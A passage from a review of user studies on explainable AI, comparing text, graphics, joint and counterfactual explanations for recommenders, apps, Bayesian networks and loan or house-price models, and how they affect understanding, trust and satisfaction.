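The reason may be that answering a counterfactual question takes more than knowing the rule. Participants spent nearly two minutes on each one, compared with a little over 50 seconds on a simulation question and less than 40 on an error-detection question. Waterschoot and colleagues point out that each answer required several simulations in a row. An explanation that states the rule doesn't do those calculations, and a person who knows the rule can still make mistakes or lose patience. Many people could answer the simpler questions without an explanation, so the task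 may have been too easy in some parts and too hard in others for the explanations to help. The researchers themselves think it more likely that participants stopped once they understood the system well enough for their purposes.

The fall in self-ratings also affects how to read the null result for self-reported understanding. The analysis used the ratings people gave after the test, when they had just answered six questions. If a sentence or chart had made people feel more confident after the training, a difficult test might have reduced that difference. People who use a restaurant app never take such a test, so the earlier ratings are closer to how an explanation would make them feel.

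### What the restaurant setting leaves out

The most important limitation is that every participant could see all the ratings. These were the software's only inputs, so even the control group had all the information it used, along with a record of its choices. Few people affected by automated decisions have this much information. A rejected loan applicant, for example, doesn't see other applicants' details or the lender's decisions about them. Even group recommenders may keep individual ratings private, and Felfernig and colleagues note that explanations must then refer to the preferences of the group as a whole. An explanation might add much more when people can't inspect the data, but the restaurant study didn't hide the ratings from any group.

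The explanations were also very short. Participants who didn't see how "no real problem" related to the ratings had no worked example and couldn't ask questions. The chart came closer to a worked example, but people still had to connect its line with the sentence themselves. The null result therefore applies to one-sentence explanations, with and without this chart.

Participants had little reason to care about the answer, since the restaurants were identified only by number and the friends were fictional. Waterschoot and colleagues suggest that people may want explanations more when a decision involves a bigger investment, such as a holiday. Someone who had to eat at the recommended restaurant might also study an explanation more closely than an outsider paid to take part in a study.

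The study covered only groups in which a minority disagreed with the rest. Groups that split into two camps, or in which everyone disagrees, would produce different tables, which might make the rule easier or harder to spot. The study also did not ask participants how much they knew about AI.

### Earlier studies of fairness, consensus and satisfaction

Researchers had tested sentences like these before, but for other purposes, such as persuading group members that a choice is fair and helping them agree on it. In *Towards Social Choice-based Explanations in Group Recommender Systems*, Tran, Atas and colleagues (2019) investigated which type of explanation most increases perceived fairness, perceived consensus and satisfaction. Participants rated explanations of the additive rule and of a majority rule as the most helpful.

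Barile and colleagues saw that, with this design, someone who thinks the additive rule is fair may rate its explanation highly without having got anything from the text. They therefore added a control group without explanations and asked all participants how far they agreed that the recommendation itself was fair to all group members, that the members would agree on it, and that the members would be satisfied.

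In the first experiment, 399 people each saw one recommendation for four friends choosing among three restaurants. Some got no explanation, some a basic sentence like those in the later study, and some a detailed version that included the figures behind the choice. For the least misery strategy, the detailed version added that the restaurant's lowest rating was higher than the other restaurants' lowest ratings, which the basic sentence left out.

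The explanations did not significantly affect ratings of fairness, consensus or satisfaction (F values between 0.14 and 0.35). The merging rule had a large effect (F values between 36 and 50). Participants gave by far the worst ratings to a rule called most pleasure, which picks the restaurant with the highest single rating. Here it chose a restaurant that one friend had rated 5 and the other three had rated 1. Participants could see from the table that this was bad for most of the group, and a sentence explaining how the software chose it was unlikely to change their minds.

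The researchers suspected that three restaurants were too few for an explanation to matter, so their second experiment used five friends and ten restaurants, the format later used in the understanding study. They dropped the detailed sentences and showed each of 288 participants four types of group: one in full agreement, one in full disagreement, one split into two camps and one with a single outsider. Explanations again had no significant effect on any of the three ratings, with similarly low F values (0.27, 0.00 and 0.22).

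The effect of explanations on perceived fairness seemed to vary with the type of group (p = 0.005). But because they were testing fifteen hypotheses, Barile and colleagues had lowered their significance threshold to 0.003, so they counted this as a null result. The understanding study used only groups with an outsider, so it couldn't test for differences between group types.

Barile and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured how well participants understood the recommendations, and suggested that future work could do so. Participants took longer with an explanation than without one under approval voting and least misery, but less time under the majority rule. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra time meant that participants were correcting a wrong idea of how the software worked or that the text was needlessly complicated.

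The restaurant study with 271 participants was a direct attempt to fill this gap, and its results resemble the fairness results. The merging rule mattered, and the researchers detected no effect of explanations. The fairness results gave little reason to expect this, because fairness is a judgement about the outcome, and a clear explanation can leave that judgement unchanged or even make it worse. For example, Hugo might learn from the sentence exactly how the additive rule works and conclude that he will be outvoted every month.

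The F values also differ. They were well below 1 for fairness, consensus and satisfaction, which means that the groups with and without explanations were closer together than chance alone would typically make them. They were 1.49 for objective understanding and 2.27 for self-reported understanding, which leaves more room for a small effect. The three experiments are not independent confirmations, because Barile and Tintarev worked on all of them, and the basic sentences, the unnamed restaurants and the pool of paid participants were much the same each time.

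## Text and graphs compared: weather and sleep apps, and a probability model

The control group in the restaurant study saw every rating the software used, along with 24 of its choices. People who check a phone app usually see only the result. *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?* (Hein, Ullrich and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations in this more common situation, with a weather app and a sleep-tracking app. One group saw graphs without explanatory text, so the experiment can compare text and graphs directly.

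### A lemon tree and a sleep ring

Hein and colleagues preregistered the experiment and ran it online in German. They predicted that text and graphs would both raise objective and self-reported understanding, and that people would find the graphs more satisfying.

All 293 participants read two scenarios. In one, they look after a travelling friend's lemon tree, which stands on the balcony and can't tolerate temperatures of 0 °C or below. They check a weather app to decide whether to leave it out overnight. In the other, they have slept wearing a ring that records their sleep, and its app recommends getting up half an hour earlier.

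The 62 people in the control group saw only the forecast and the recommendation. The 119 in the text group also got a two-sentence explanation for each app. The weather explanation gave the number of degrees by which the real temperature could differ from the forecast, and the sleep explanation identified the recorded data the recommendation came from.

The 112 people in the graph group saw line graphs that the researchers designed to give the same information. On the weather graph, an area around the predicted temperature showed which other temperatures were possible. The sleep app showed a graph for each kind of data, with smileys to show why it made its recommendation.

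The control group was about half the size of the others because every explanation had two versions, one suggesting that the app was reliable and one suggesting that it wasn't. The researchers divided participants among five conditions, only one of which had no explanation.

After each scenario, participants rated the statement "I have understood the functioning of the app" from 1 to 7. They also chose which of four descriptions best matched how the app worked. This multiple-choice question tests only whether someone recognises a correct description, unlike a simulation question.

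### Results for the two apps

Text improved objective understanding, but no other comparison with the control group was significant:

| Comparison | Objective understanding | Self-reported understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Text against control | 0.24 higher, p < 0.001 | Not significant, p = 0.111 |
| Graph against control | Not significant, p = 0.073 | Not significant, p = 0.968 |
| Text against graph | 0.13 higher, p = 0.008 | 0.35 higher, p = 0.021 |

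The article is inconsistent about the scale of the objective score. In the main text, a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, but a note under a table gives the range as 0 to 2, as if the researchers had added up the scores for the two apps. The published average of 0.72 and standard deviation of 0.33 rule out a sum, because scores of 0, 1 or 2 with that average would have a standard deviation of at least 0.45. The score must therefore be the share of the two questions that a person got right, which makes the gain from text 24 percentage points. The published differences imply that the control group got about 58 per cent right, the graph group 69 per cent and the text group 82 per cent.

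The graph group scored about 11 points higher than the control group, and a rough calculation gives a confidence interval from just below zero to about 23 points. So despite the null result, the graphs might have helped almost as much as the text did, or not at all.

The small control group also affects the result for self-reported understanding. Judging from the published p-values, the text group rated its understanding about 0.3 points higher than the control group did. That is nearly as large as the significant 0.35-point gap between the text and graph groups. If the control group had been as large as the other two, a gap of 0.3 would have been close to the threshold for significance. The graph group's ratings were practically the same as the control group's.

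Ratings also had little room to rise. They averaged 6.05 out of 7 across all participants and about 5.9 in the control group, even though that group got roughly four in ten questions wrong. One reason, which Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach (2026) suggest in later work, may be that users who don't understand what a technology is doing don't feel that anything is missing. Someone who takes the forecast for a plain fact about tonight's temperature has no reason to feel confused.

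### The correlation between felt and tested understanding

Hein and colleagues found a correlation of 0.13 between participants' ratings of how well they understood the apps and their test scores, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is statistically significant but very weak. Differences in the ratings account for less than 2 per cent of the differences in test scores.

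Self-reported understanding correlated much more strongly with people's satisfaction with the explanation (0.48). Test scores did not correlate significantly with satisfaction or with ratings of the app as a whole. A designer would have learned almost nothing from any of these ratings about who had understood the apps.

The correlation may look weaker than it is partly because the measures were coarse. With one question per app, a person could score only 0, 0.5 or 1, and most ratings were near the top of their scale.

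But *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a much finer test and also found a weak relationship between people's ratings and their predictions. In the study, 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify 20 line graphs, with highlighted sections as explanations. They then rated five statements about the explanations, including whether they understood how the AI worked. The ratings correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83), but overall they correlated at most 0.24 with the share of correct predictions. Those correlations rose to between 0.28 and 0.43 when the highlights were completely accurate. With less accurate highlights, most were close to zero.

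Asking people to compare graphics doesn't seem to work better. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021), a review of research on how the public reads graphics about uncertain forecasts, describes a 2015 study by Lorenz and colleagues. They asked people which climate graphic they found easiest to understand, then tested them on the content. The answers were largely uncorrelated with the test results, although people tended to prefer the graphics they thought they understood.

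### Why the graphs may have helped less

The test may have favoured text. Participants had to choose between written descriptions, and some in the text group may have recognised the one they had just read. The graph group had to translate a picture into words to find the matching option. Hein and colleagues consider the related possibility that people remember in words how a system works, which would give text an advantage outside the experiment too.

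People may also have misread the weather graph. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* presents evidence that people often mistake a graphic about uncertainty for one showing a definite quantity. In one study it covers, people who saw a cone of possible hurricane paths wrongly concluded that the damage would increase over time. Similarly, someone checking on the lemon tree could read the lower edge of the area as the temperature expected later in the night. A written statement that the forecast may be off by a certain number of degrees is harder to misread.

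The differences between the apps fit this account to some extent. Text had a larger advantage over graphs for the weather app than for the sleep app, in both self-reported understanding and satisfaction. The researchers note that the weather graph showed a range of uncertainty, while the sleep graphs had smileys that made them easy to interpret. But participants also had more experience with weather apps, and may have been confused by an unfamiliar display. Objective understanding did not differ significantly between the apps (p = 0.105), so the evidence that the weather graph in particular confused people comes only from their ratings.

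The prediction that people would prefer graphs also failed. The text group was 0.84 points more satisfied with its explanation than the graph group, on a seven-point scale. The graph group rated its apps 0.52 points higher than the control group did for being stimulating and novel, but overall ratings of the user experience hardly differed between the groups.

Participants in all these experiments only imagined using an app. They had no real tree at risk and could not see over several nights how far off the forecasts were. Students made up 87 per cent of the sample, and the average age was 24. Other people may find line graphs harder to read, so text could have a larger advantage for them.

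*Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* cites research showing that people already expect forecasts to be somewhat wrong, and more wrong the further ahead they look. Some people in the control group may therefore have picked the right description in the weather question without learning anything from the app.

### Explaining a Bayesian network

Hein and colleagues suggest that combining text and graphs may work best, but they didn't test it. Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues tested the combination on a much harder topic in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (2025). A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, which show how the probability of one variable depends on others. When someone enters a known fact, the software uses these dependencies to update the probabilities of the other variables.

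One of the networks in the experiment is about Dermascare, an invented skin disease that people can get from visiting Podunk Beach. In the published example, learning that somebody used Dunkalot Sunscreen raises the probability that they have the disease by 28 percentage points. The sunscreen itself lowers the probability by 4 points, but people who use it have probably been to the beach, which raises the probability by 32 points.

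One known fact can also change how strongly another counts as evidence. The disease Dermascare makes skin peel, but so can a genetic mutation. Peeling is strong evidence of Dermascare until one learns that the person has the mutation, which could explain the peeling on its own. The diagram shows all the arrows involved, but most people would struggle to work out this effect from them.

Nyberg and colleagues compared four versions of the software:

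- The control group saw the standard display, with the arrows and the updated probabilities, and a scale that translated percentages into phrases such as "moderately increases".
- The text group also had a box that listed how much each known fact changed the probability of the disease, and through which connections.
- The graphics group saw almost the same information as colours on the diagram, with animations that followed the arrows one by one.
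- The combined group got the text, the colours and the animations.

The researchers wrote the texts and made the animations by hand, following templates that software could later fill in. They recruited participants in the United Kingdom through Prolific. Everyone first took a tutorial on Bayesian networks and had to answer at least half of its questions correctly. After 55 people dropped out, ran out of time or failed the tutorial, 124 remained, with 30 to 32 in each group. They practised with their version of the software and then answered 40 questions about two networks. They earned 25p for each correct answer, and the session typically took 54 minutes.

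The researchers made two versions of each network, with different correct answers, to stop people from answering by common sense. In one version the sunscreen's effect came mainly through the beach, and in the other it came mainly through the direct connection.

### Which questions the explanations helped with

Thirteen of the 40 questions were controls that participants could answer from the background story and the plain network. The other 27 were of four types:

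- Single facts: which of the known facts does most to raise the probability of the disease? (11 questions)
- Interacting facts: how much would peeling raise the probability if nobody knew about the mutation? (7 questions)
- Paths: how much does the sunscreen change the probability by way of the beach? (6 questions)
- Paths with further reasoning: what would happen to the probability if it turned out that the person had also eaten an ice cream sold at the beach? (3 questions)

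All three kinds of explanation significantly improved answers about single facts, interacting facts and paths. People who saw an explanation scored 21 to 51 percentage points higher than the control group, depending on the explanation and question type. These gains are much larger than text's six-point lead in the restaurant study.

The table shows the odds ratios that Nyberg and colleagues published. An odds ratio of 4 means that a group's odds of answering correctly were four times the control group's. If the control group got 40 per cent of answers right, the other group would have got about 73 per cent right.

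| Question type | Text | Graphics | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| Interacting facts | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Paths | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

For the questions that needed further reasoning, the researchers detected no benefit from any explanation. To answer the question about ice cream, participants had to see that eating it makes a beach visit more likely, which in turn makes the disease more likely. The explanations described how the beach affected the disease but left people to make the connection with ice cream. Nyberg and colleagues think the training was too short for this. The study also had only three such questions, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

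The other three types of question were much closer to tests of reading comprehension. When the question asked which fact did most to raise the probability, the answer was in the first line of the text box, and the graphics group could find it by looking for the darkest green. The control group couldn't look it up. It also couldn't try out the facts one at a time, as users of real Bayesian network software can, because the researchers had removed that function. The large effects therefore show that people could find and use the information in the explanations. They are weaker evidence that people could now reason about the network themselves, and a control group with the full software might have done better.

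Answers to the control questions suggest that the explanations did not simply make people try harder. If they had, people should have answered these questions better too, but the researchers detected no such improvement. People who took longer also did not do much better, unlike in the admissions experiment, where extra time went with higher scores.

Nyberg and colleagues asked participants how usable the software was, but not how well they understood the networks. The average usability rating was 50 out of 100 in the control group and between 58 and 60 in the others. People who answered more questions correctly tended to give higher ratings, although nobody had told them their scores. The correlation was 0.41, much stronger than the 0.13 for the apps, probably because forty difficult questions gave people a better idea of how they were doing than one question about a weather forecast.

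In *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín relied on ratings instead of testing people's understanding. They recruited 124 people and analysed the responses of 88. Each participant saw a network's prediction about a car accident, first without an explanation and then with text and a diagram. Most agreed that the explanation helped them understand. But there was no separate control group, and people rated different statements before and after the explanation, so the ratings can't show how much understanding improved. In the comments, some participants said the written explanation helped them most, and some were confused because the diagram showed only the final probabilities while the text described them changing step by step.

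### Text, graphics or both

The combined group had the highest odds ratio for all three question types in the table, but the direct comparisons between explanations are less clear evidence for multimodal explanations. Nyberg and colleagues compared the combination with text alone and with graphics alone on each of the four question types, and report significant advantages in two of the eight comparisons. These are over graphics on single facts (p = 0.007) and over text on paths, but the article's appendix gives a p-value of 0.075 for the second after correction for multiple comparisons, which is not significant.

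The experiment gave reasonable evidence that adding text to graphics helped with one type of question, but only a hint that adding graphics to text helped with another. With about 30 people per group, it could easily have missed real advantages. The earlier study *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (2021) also favoured combining a picture with short, precise text, though it reports this only as an impression. In the restaurant study, by contrast, people who saw text with a chart scored slightly lower than those who saw only the text.

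Text improved test scores in both the app experiment and the network experiment. Graphics clearly improved them only in the network experiment, where people had practised reading the colours, had to play the animations and earned money for right answers. Users of the weather app saw an unfamiliar graph only once. Training may explain the difference, but the graphics also served very different purposes. The animations showed a chain of causes step by step, while the weather graph had to convey the idea of uncertainty without words. In both experiments the graphics were themselves the explanation, unlike the decorative illustrations that some recommenders put next to a text.

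Nyberg and colleagues also recognise that their questions favoured text, because people could take the answers almost directly from the wording. They found it noteworthy that the graphics group still did nearly as well, especially as its members had by chance scored lower on a test of spatial ability. Adjusting for that difference didn't change the conclusions. An experiment that included visual questions, such as marking the range of possible temperatures on a blank chart, could show how much of text's advantage comes from the format of the questions.

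Text helped in these two experiments. The restaurant study found no measurable gain, but its control group could already see everything the software used. Without the text, someone looking at the sleep app couldn't know which data it used, and someone looking at the plain network couldn't see how much each fact contributed. On questions that required several further steps, such as those about the ice cream or the changed restaurant ratings, none of the explanations in either study measurably helped.

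## Film and news recommendations: text with and without illustrations

People who get a film recommendation are in much the same position as users of the sleep app, because they see a suggestion but little of the data behind it. Wang, Boerman and colleagues (2026), in *When recommendations are explainable*, had 277 people use a film recommender in a laboratory while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Unlike the restaurant study, this experiment found that explanations improved both objective and self-reported understanding. (The lead researcher, Chenyue Wang, is not the Wang of Wang and Yin.)

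### Explaining one film, the whole system, or both

The researchers compared local and global explanations with joint ones, which account for a single recommendation and also describe the system in general. Wang (2026), in *Is explanation the cure?*, a doctoral thesis that includes the film experiment, gives examples along these lines:

| Scope | Example |
|---|---|
| Local | We suggest this film because it has the same actor as another one you watched. |
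| Global | The system bases its recommendations on how popular each genre is. |
| Joint | We used AI to compare the film's features with your profile data. This science-fiction film is a 75 per cent fit. |

The joint example tells people what the system compares and then gives the result for one film as an example. Without the first part, people who read about the 75 per cent would not know which things had to match.

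Each kind of explanation came either as text alone or as text with graphic illustrations. This made six groups, plus a control group that saw no explanations. If the researchers divided participants evenly, each group had about 40 people. Each person saw only one version and, as in the restaurant study, nobody saw graphics without text.

Participants reported how well they understood the recommender, and the researchers separately measured how accurate that understanding was. The researchers also measured trust (willingness to rely on the system without being able to check it) and attitude (overall opinion of the system).

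Joint explanations led to better results than no explanation on all four outcomes, and to higher objective and self-reported understanding than local or global explanations. The researchers found no evidence that local and global explanations differed in how well they worked, but the study was fairly small. With about 80 people per kind of explanation, a simple comparison would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.44 standard deviations, and could easily miss a smaller one.

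In a simple comparison of 80 people who saw joint explanations with 40 who saw none, a gap would need to be nearly 0.4 standard deviations to be significant. The gains in the sample were therefore probably not tiny, although small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate the true effect.

A joint explanation also contains more information than a local or global one, so its advantage may come from the amount of information rather than from combining the two types. Researchers could test this by comparing joint explanations with longer local ones that list several ways the film matches the user's profile.

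*Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the best type of explanation depends on what people want to do with it. The paper reports an exploratory study and a controlled study of a system that recommends research papers. Local and global explanations together seemed to help people more than either alone when they wanted to know how to improve their recommendations. But a global explanation alone seemed better for quickly spotting the system's mistakes, such as recommending an irrelevant paper or leaving out a relevant one. Both findings are tentative because each study had only 30 participants.

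### What the illustrations changed

In the film experiment, text-only joint explanations produced modest but significant improvements in trust and attitude. These improvements disappeared when the researchers added illustrations. The illustrations reduced understanding less than they reduced trust and attitude, and they affected local and global explanations less than joint ones.

"Disappeared" may be too strong. A study will often fail to detect a modest gain in a group of about 40 people, so trust may also have risen in the illustrated group, but by less. Showing that the groups differ requires comparing the illustrated and unillustrated versions directly, because a significant result in one group and a null result in the other are not enough.

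Wang suggests that pictures help only when they organise the information in the text, and otherwise give people more to process. In the eye-tracking data, people spent a similar amount of time on explanations with and without illustrations, and the illustrations raised total viewing time only slightly. But eye tracking records where people look, not how hard they think, so the illustrations may still have required more mental effort. People might also have trusted the system less because they disliked the style of the pictures.

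The animations in the network experiment improved test scores, so this result does not show that graphics are harmful in general. An illustration may add little to a sentence about a 75 per cent fit.

### Time spent looking at the explanation

Wang cites research in which users ignored explanations or misremembered whether they had seen one, so the film researchers measured the total time each person spent looking at the parts of the screen that contained the explanation.

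People looked longer at joint explanations than at local or global ones, and those who looked longer had better objective and self-reported understanding. The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of an explanation's effect came through looking time. As a hypothetical example, suppose a joint explanation keeps people looking five seconds longer than a local one and, among people who saw the same explanation, each extra second goes with two more points on the test. The analysis would then attribute ten points of the joint group's lead to looking time. If the full lead were twelve points, the other two would come from something else.

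In the film experiment, the time people spent looking at an explanation accounted for at least part of the improvement in understanding from joint explanations. It did not account for their effect on people's trust in the recommender or attitude towards it.

This analysis is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the comparison between groups because people chose how much time to spend, as they did in the admissions experiment. Someone curious about technology may read more carefully and also do better on the test for other reasons.

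Joint explanations take longer to read because they contain more, so looking time may partly measure the length of the text. A long look can also indicate confusion, as Wang acknowledges. A stronger test would show everyone the same explanation and randomly vary how long it stays on the screen.

People in a laboratory who know that a device is tracking their eyes may read an explanation they would skip at home. The experiment is good evidence about what people can learn from an explanation they have looked at, but it may overestimate the benefit in everyday use.

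### News recommendations and AI competence

The follow-up experiment ran online, without eye tracking. It used a news recommender and a quota sample of the Dutch population. The researchers recruited set numbers of people from different groups so that the sample would resemble the country. Participants saw either a text-only joint explanation or no explanation.

On average, the explanation again improved objective and self-reported understanding, so the benefit of joint text explanations is not limited to films or the laboratory. But this experiment did not include illustrations or separate local and global explanations, so it could not repeat the other comparisons.

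The researchers also measured participants' AI competence, which they divided into knowledge of how algorithms work, practical skill in recognising and influencing them, and attitudes towards AI. Competence moderated the effect of the explanation, meaning that people with more knowledge, more skill and more positive attitudes gained more understanding from it. People with less competence generally showed no comparable gain, and their trust and attitudes hardly changed.

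An average can hide such a pattern completely. In this invented example, half the participants have high AI competence and half have low competence:

| | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High competence | 60% | 76% | 16 points |
| Low competence | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Everyone | 50% | 58% | 8 points |

Readers who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the explanation raised scores by eight points, although nobody in the example can expect that gain. They also wouldn't learn that the gap between the two halves grew from 20 points to 36.

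The average gain also depends on who takes part. With the same explanation and the same test, a sample in which nine out of ten people have high competence would gain about 14 points, while a sample in which one in ten does would gain less than two, which would count as a null result in most experiments. Two studies of the same explanation can therefore have different results simply because they recruited different people.

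Wang concludes that explanations could widen the gap between people who understand AI and people who don't. In the news experiment, more competent people understood the recommender better even without an explanation, so the people who most needed help seem to have benefited least. In an earlier survey of 1,088 Dutch people over the age of 16, *The artificial intelligence divide* (Wang, Boerman and colleagues, 2025), the groups with the least knowledge and skill tended to be older and less educated, and did less to protect their privacy.

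Those differences make it hard to say that AI competence was the cause. Researchers can randomly assign explanations but not years of schooling, and a person who knows little about algorithms may also be less used to reading abstract text or less interested in the study. Part of the competence measure is also self-reported, and Wang notes that people often misjudge their abilities. Researchers could test the role of competence by first giving half of the less competent participants a short lesson about recommenders, then checking whether the explanation helps them more.

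The lack of a detected gain among less competent people also doesn't prove that the explanation was useless to them. They may have gained too little for the experiment to detect. Cheng and colleagues had about 40 people per group, so they could have missed a similar difference between people with more and less technical literacy.

In an exploratory analysis, Wang also examined how understanding might relate to trust. The data fitted a sequence in which the explanation improved objective understanding, people then felt that they understood more, and this led to more trust and a better opinion of the system. But this fit does not establish the order of events. Liking the recommender may instead have led people to rate their own understanding higher.

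### A preference for visual explanations

Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about graphics in *Visual or Textual*. They studied CourseMapper, which recommends videos and Wikipedia articles to students based on concepts they have marked as not understood. CourseMapper can explain a recommendation visually, with colour bands, bar charts and a word cloud, or in sentences that give the same similarity scores.

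The study ran online, in one-to-one Zoom sessions with 54 people from universities and academic networks in Germany, Pakistan and Iran. Everyone tried both formats, starting with one chosen at random, and rated the system after each:

| What participants rated | Text | Visual | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of control (1–5) | 3.85 | 3.98 | 0.378 |
| Transparency (1–5) | 3.85 | 3.94 | 0.426 |
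| Trust (1–7) | 5.28 | 5.64 | 0.007 |
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 4.01 | 4.21 | 0.014 |

Visual explanations led to significantly higher trust and satisfaction, and 46 of the 54 participants preferred them. Many said these explanations were quick and easy to understand. But transparency, the rating closest to self-reported understanding, was almost the same for both formats. When asked directly which format gave a greater sense of transparency, 32 people chose the visual one, 11 chose text and 11 saw no difference. People may express a clear preference when comparing two things, even if they rate them almost equally one at a time.

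The colour bands were visible immediately, while people using the text version had to press a button to see the similarity scores. Some participants gave this as a reason for preferring the visual version, so a text version that showed the scores immediately might have done better.

Ain and colleagues write that visual explanations increased "appropriate trust", which they define as relying on the system when it is right and recognising when it is wrong. Their questionnaire can't show this because it measured how much people trusted the system, not whether they trusted the right recommendations.

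They also checked whether personality, technical expertise and similar characteristics changed the effect of the format. They found no sign that technical expertise did. This doesn't contradict the news experiment, which compared giving an explanation with giving none and tested what people had learned.

The CourseMapper study is reasonable evidence that university users like its participants enjoy a well-designed visual explanation more than a wordy one. But it had no control group without explanations and didn't test objective understanding, so it can't show that participants understood the recommender better with either format, or better than they would have without any explanation. Ain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Szymanski and colleagues in which users preferred visual explanations but lay users performed better with text.

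## Counterfactual explanations given as single points or as ranges

Joint explanations may have done best in the film experiment simply because they contained more information. The same question comes up with counterfactual explanations, which can be more or less detailed. Suppose the lender states incomes per year, so that Ana's €3,000 a month becomes €36,000. Her letter could contain either of these sentences:

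- With an income of €42,000 you would have been accepted.
- With any income between €42,000 and €60,000 you would have been accepted.

Researchers call the first a point counterfactual and the second an interval or region-based counterfactual. Both are true under the lender's rule. Ana can't tell from the point counterfactual whether €45,000 would also have been enough. She will probably assume so, because lenders usually prefer higher incomes, but common sense wouldn't help her much with an input such as the length of the loan. With the interval, she knows the answer for every income up to €60,000 but not beyond. The software would also accept €70,000, but Ana could easily mistake the top of the range for a limit.

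A counterfactual explanation can give ranges for several inputs at once, such as income and loan amount. It then guarantees a different decision only for people whose values fall within all the ranges.

Ranges are also easier to act on. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) present a way to compute them in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*. They point out that most methods offer a single counterfactual, which the user may not be able to achieve. Ana can't choose her exact salary, but she might find a job that pays between €42,000 and €60,000.

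### Ranges against points on loan decisions

In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) compared counterfactual explanations given as single points with those given as ranges. They trained a model to approve or reject loan applications using the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan term. They showed 252 adults in the United States rejected applications, each with a counterfactual explanation.

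About half the participants saw single-point explanations and half saw ranges. Within each half, participants saw a table of numbers, a written sentence, or a set of number lines with the values marked, but never a combination of these. Every group got an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either type is better than none.

The test had twelve questions, four of each of these types:

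- Which of two changes is more likely to get this application approved, or would neither help?
- Would the system approve this new application?
- Which value in this approved application, if it changed slightly, would be most likely to lead to a rejection?

The ranges had a very large advantage:

| Measure | Points | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 12 | 5.5 | 9.2 |
| Self-reported understanding (0–25) | 13.5 | 18.3 |
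| "Very likely" chosen over "somewhat likely" (0–4) | 1.3 | 2.2 |

All three differences are highly significant. Someone guessing at random would get a little over four answers right, assuming either degree of likelihood counted as correct if it was on the right side. People who saw points therefore got only about one more answer right than they would have by guessing.

The design of the questions probably explains much of this gap. Each question came with a new explanation, which stayed on the screen while people answered. The third type of question used an application that met the explanation, but with one value moved close to the end of its approved range. People who saw ranges could look for the value nearest to an end, while people who saw points didn't know where the ranges ended and had to guess from how far each value was from the point.

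Participants' descriptions of their reasoning fit this account. Of the 125 people who saw points, 45 said they judged an application by how close it was to the values in the explanation. This method is unreliable because a nearby value can still lead to a rejection. Of the 127 who saw ranges, 59 said they checked whether values fell inside the ranges, and 42 said they looked for the value with the least room to change.

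The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can use a range to answer questions about the case it explains. That matters to Ana because she would have the letter in front of her when deciding what to change. It is weaker evidence that she would understand the software better, because no question tested what people could predict after the explanation was removed.

Offering more counterfactuals seems to help even without ranges. In a 2023 loan experiment by Bove and colleagues, which Kölmel and colleagues summarise, people who could explore several counterfactuals had better objective and self-reported understanding than those who saw only one.

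Neither points nor ranges explained why the system had its limits. VanNostrand and colleagues deliberately included some counterintuitive cases, such as an applicant who could get approval by asking for a larger loan. In their comments, 69 participants expressed confusion about why the system required particular values, and a few suspected that the lender was trying to push people into debt. A counterfactual explanation can be accurate and easy to follow but still leave people thinking that the decision makes no sense.

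People who rated their understanding higher also tended to score higher on the test, unlike in the app experiment. But the published analysis pooled both groups, and the ranges raised both ratings and scores. This difference between the groups alone would produce a correlation, even if nobody within either group could judge their own understanding.

### Tables, sentences and number lines

The form of presentation had no significant effect on objective or self-reported understanding. VanNostrand and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The objective understanding scores were 22 times as likely if presentation made no difference as if it did, which is better evidence than a null result alone. For self-reported understanding the factor was about five, which is more modest evidence.

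The researchers made the three forms as similar as possible, with the same information, colours and page layout. This makes the comparison fair, but a bolder design might have helped more. The researchers had expected presentation to matter partly because of the 2021 study by Szymanski and colleagues, in which a hybrid of text and graphics led to the best objective understanding. They didn't test a hybrid.

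People did answer the twelve questions faster with number lines, taking about six minutes compared with about eight with sentences, probably because they had to reread the sentences to find a particular value. Someone who isn't paid to finish might give up sooner with the sentences.

### House prices with and without an explanation

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) added the control group that was missing from the loan experiment. The researchers asked 236 people on Mechanical Turk to estimate the prices of Dutch houses with the help of an AI model. The model used ten facts about each house, such as its living area, garden size and year of construction. They wanted a decent but not outstanding model, so that people would have a reason to question it.

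The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions: no explanation, feature importance, a point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. The counterfactuals showed how a house would have to differ for the AI to predict a price €50,000 lower. They also varied whether the explanation came as sentences, a table or a picture, and the main results held when they took this into account.

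Each person saw only one type of explanation, so the comparison between explanations is between-subjects, with about 59 people per condition if the groups were equal. Röber and colleagues call the design within-subjects, although only the three blocks of tasks were the same for everyone.

In the first block, participants saw the facts about 20 houses, the AI's predictions and any explanations. They estimated each house's true price and then learned what it was.

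In the second block, participants saw only the facts about another 20 houses. They estimated each house's true price and the AI's prediction. After each answer, they saw the true price, the AI's prediction and, unless they were in the control group, the explanation.

In the third block, participants decided for each of 30 houses whether to let the AI estimate the price or estimate it themselves. For half the houses, the researchers hid three of the ten facts. Smaller errors gave participants a better chance of winning a £50 gift card.

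The table compares each type of explanation with the control group:

| Task | Feature importance | Point | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1: estimate the true price, with the AI's prediction visible | Not significant (p = 0.163) | Not significant (p = 0.079) | Smaller error (p < 0.05) |
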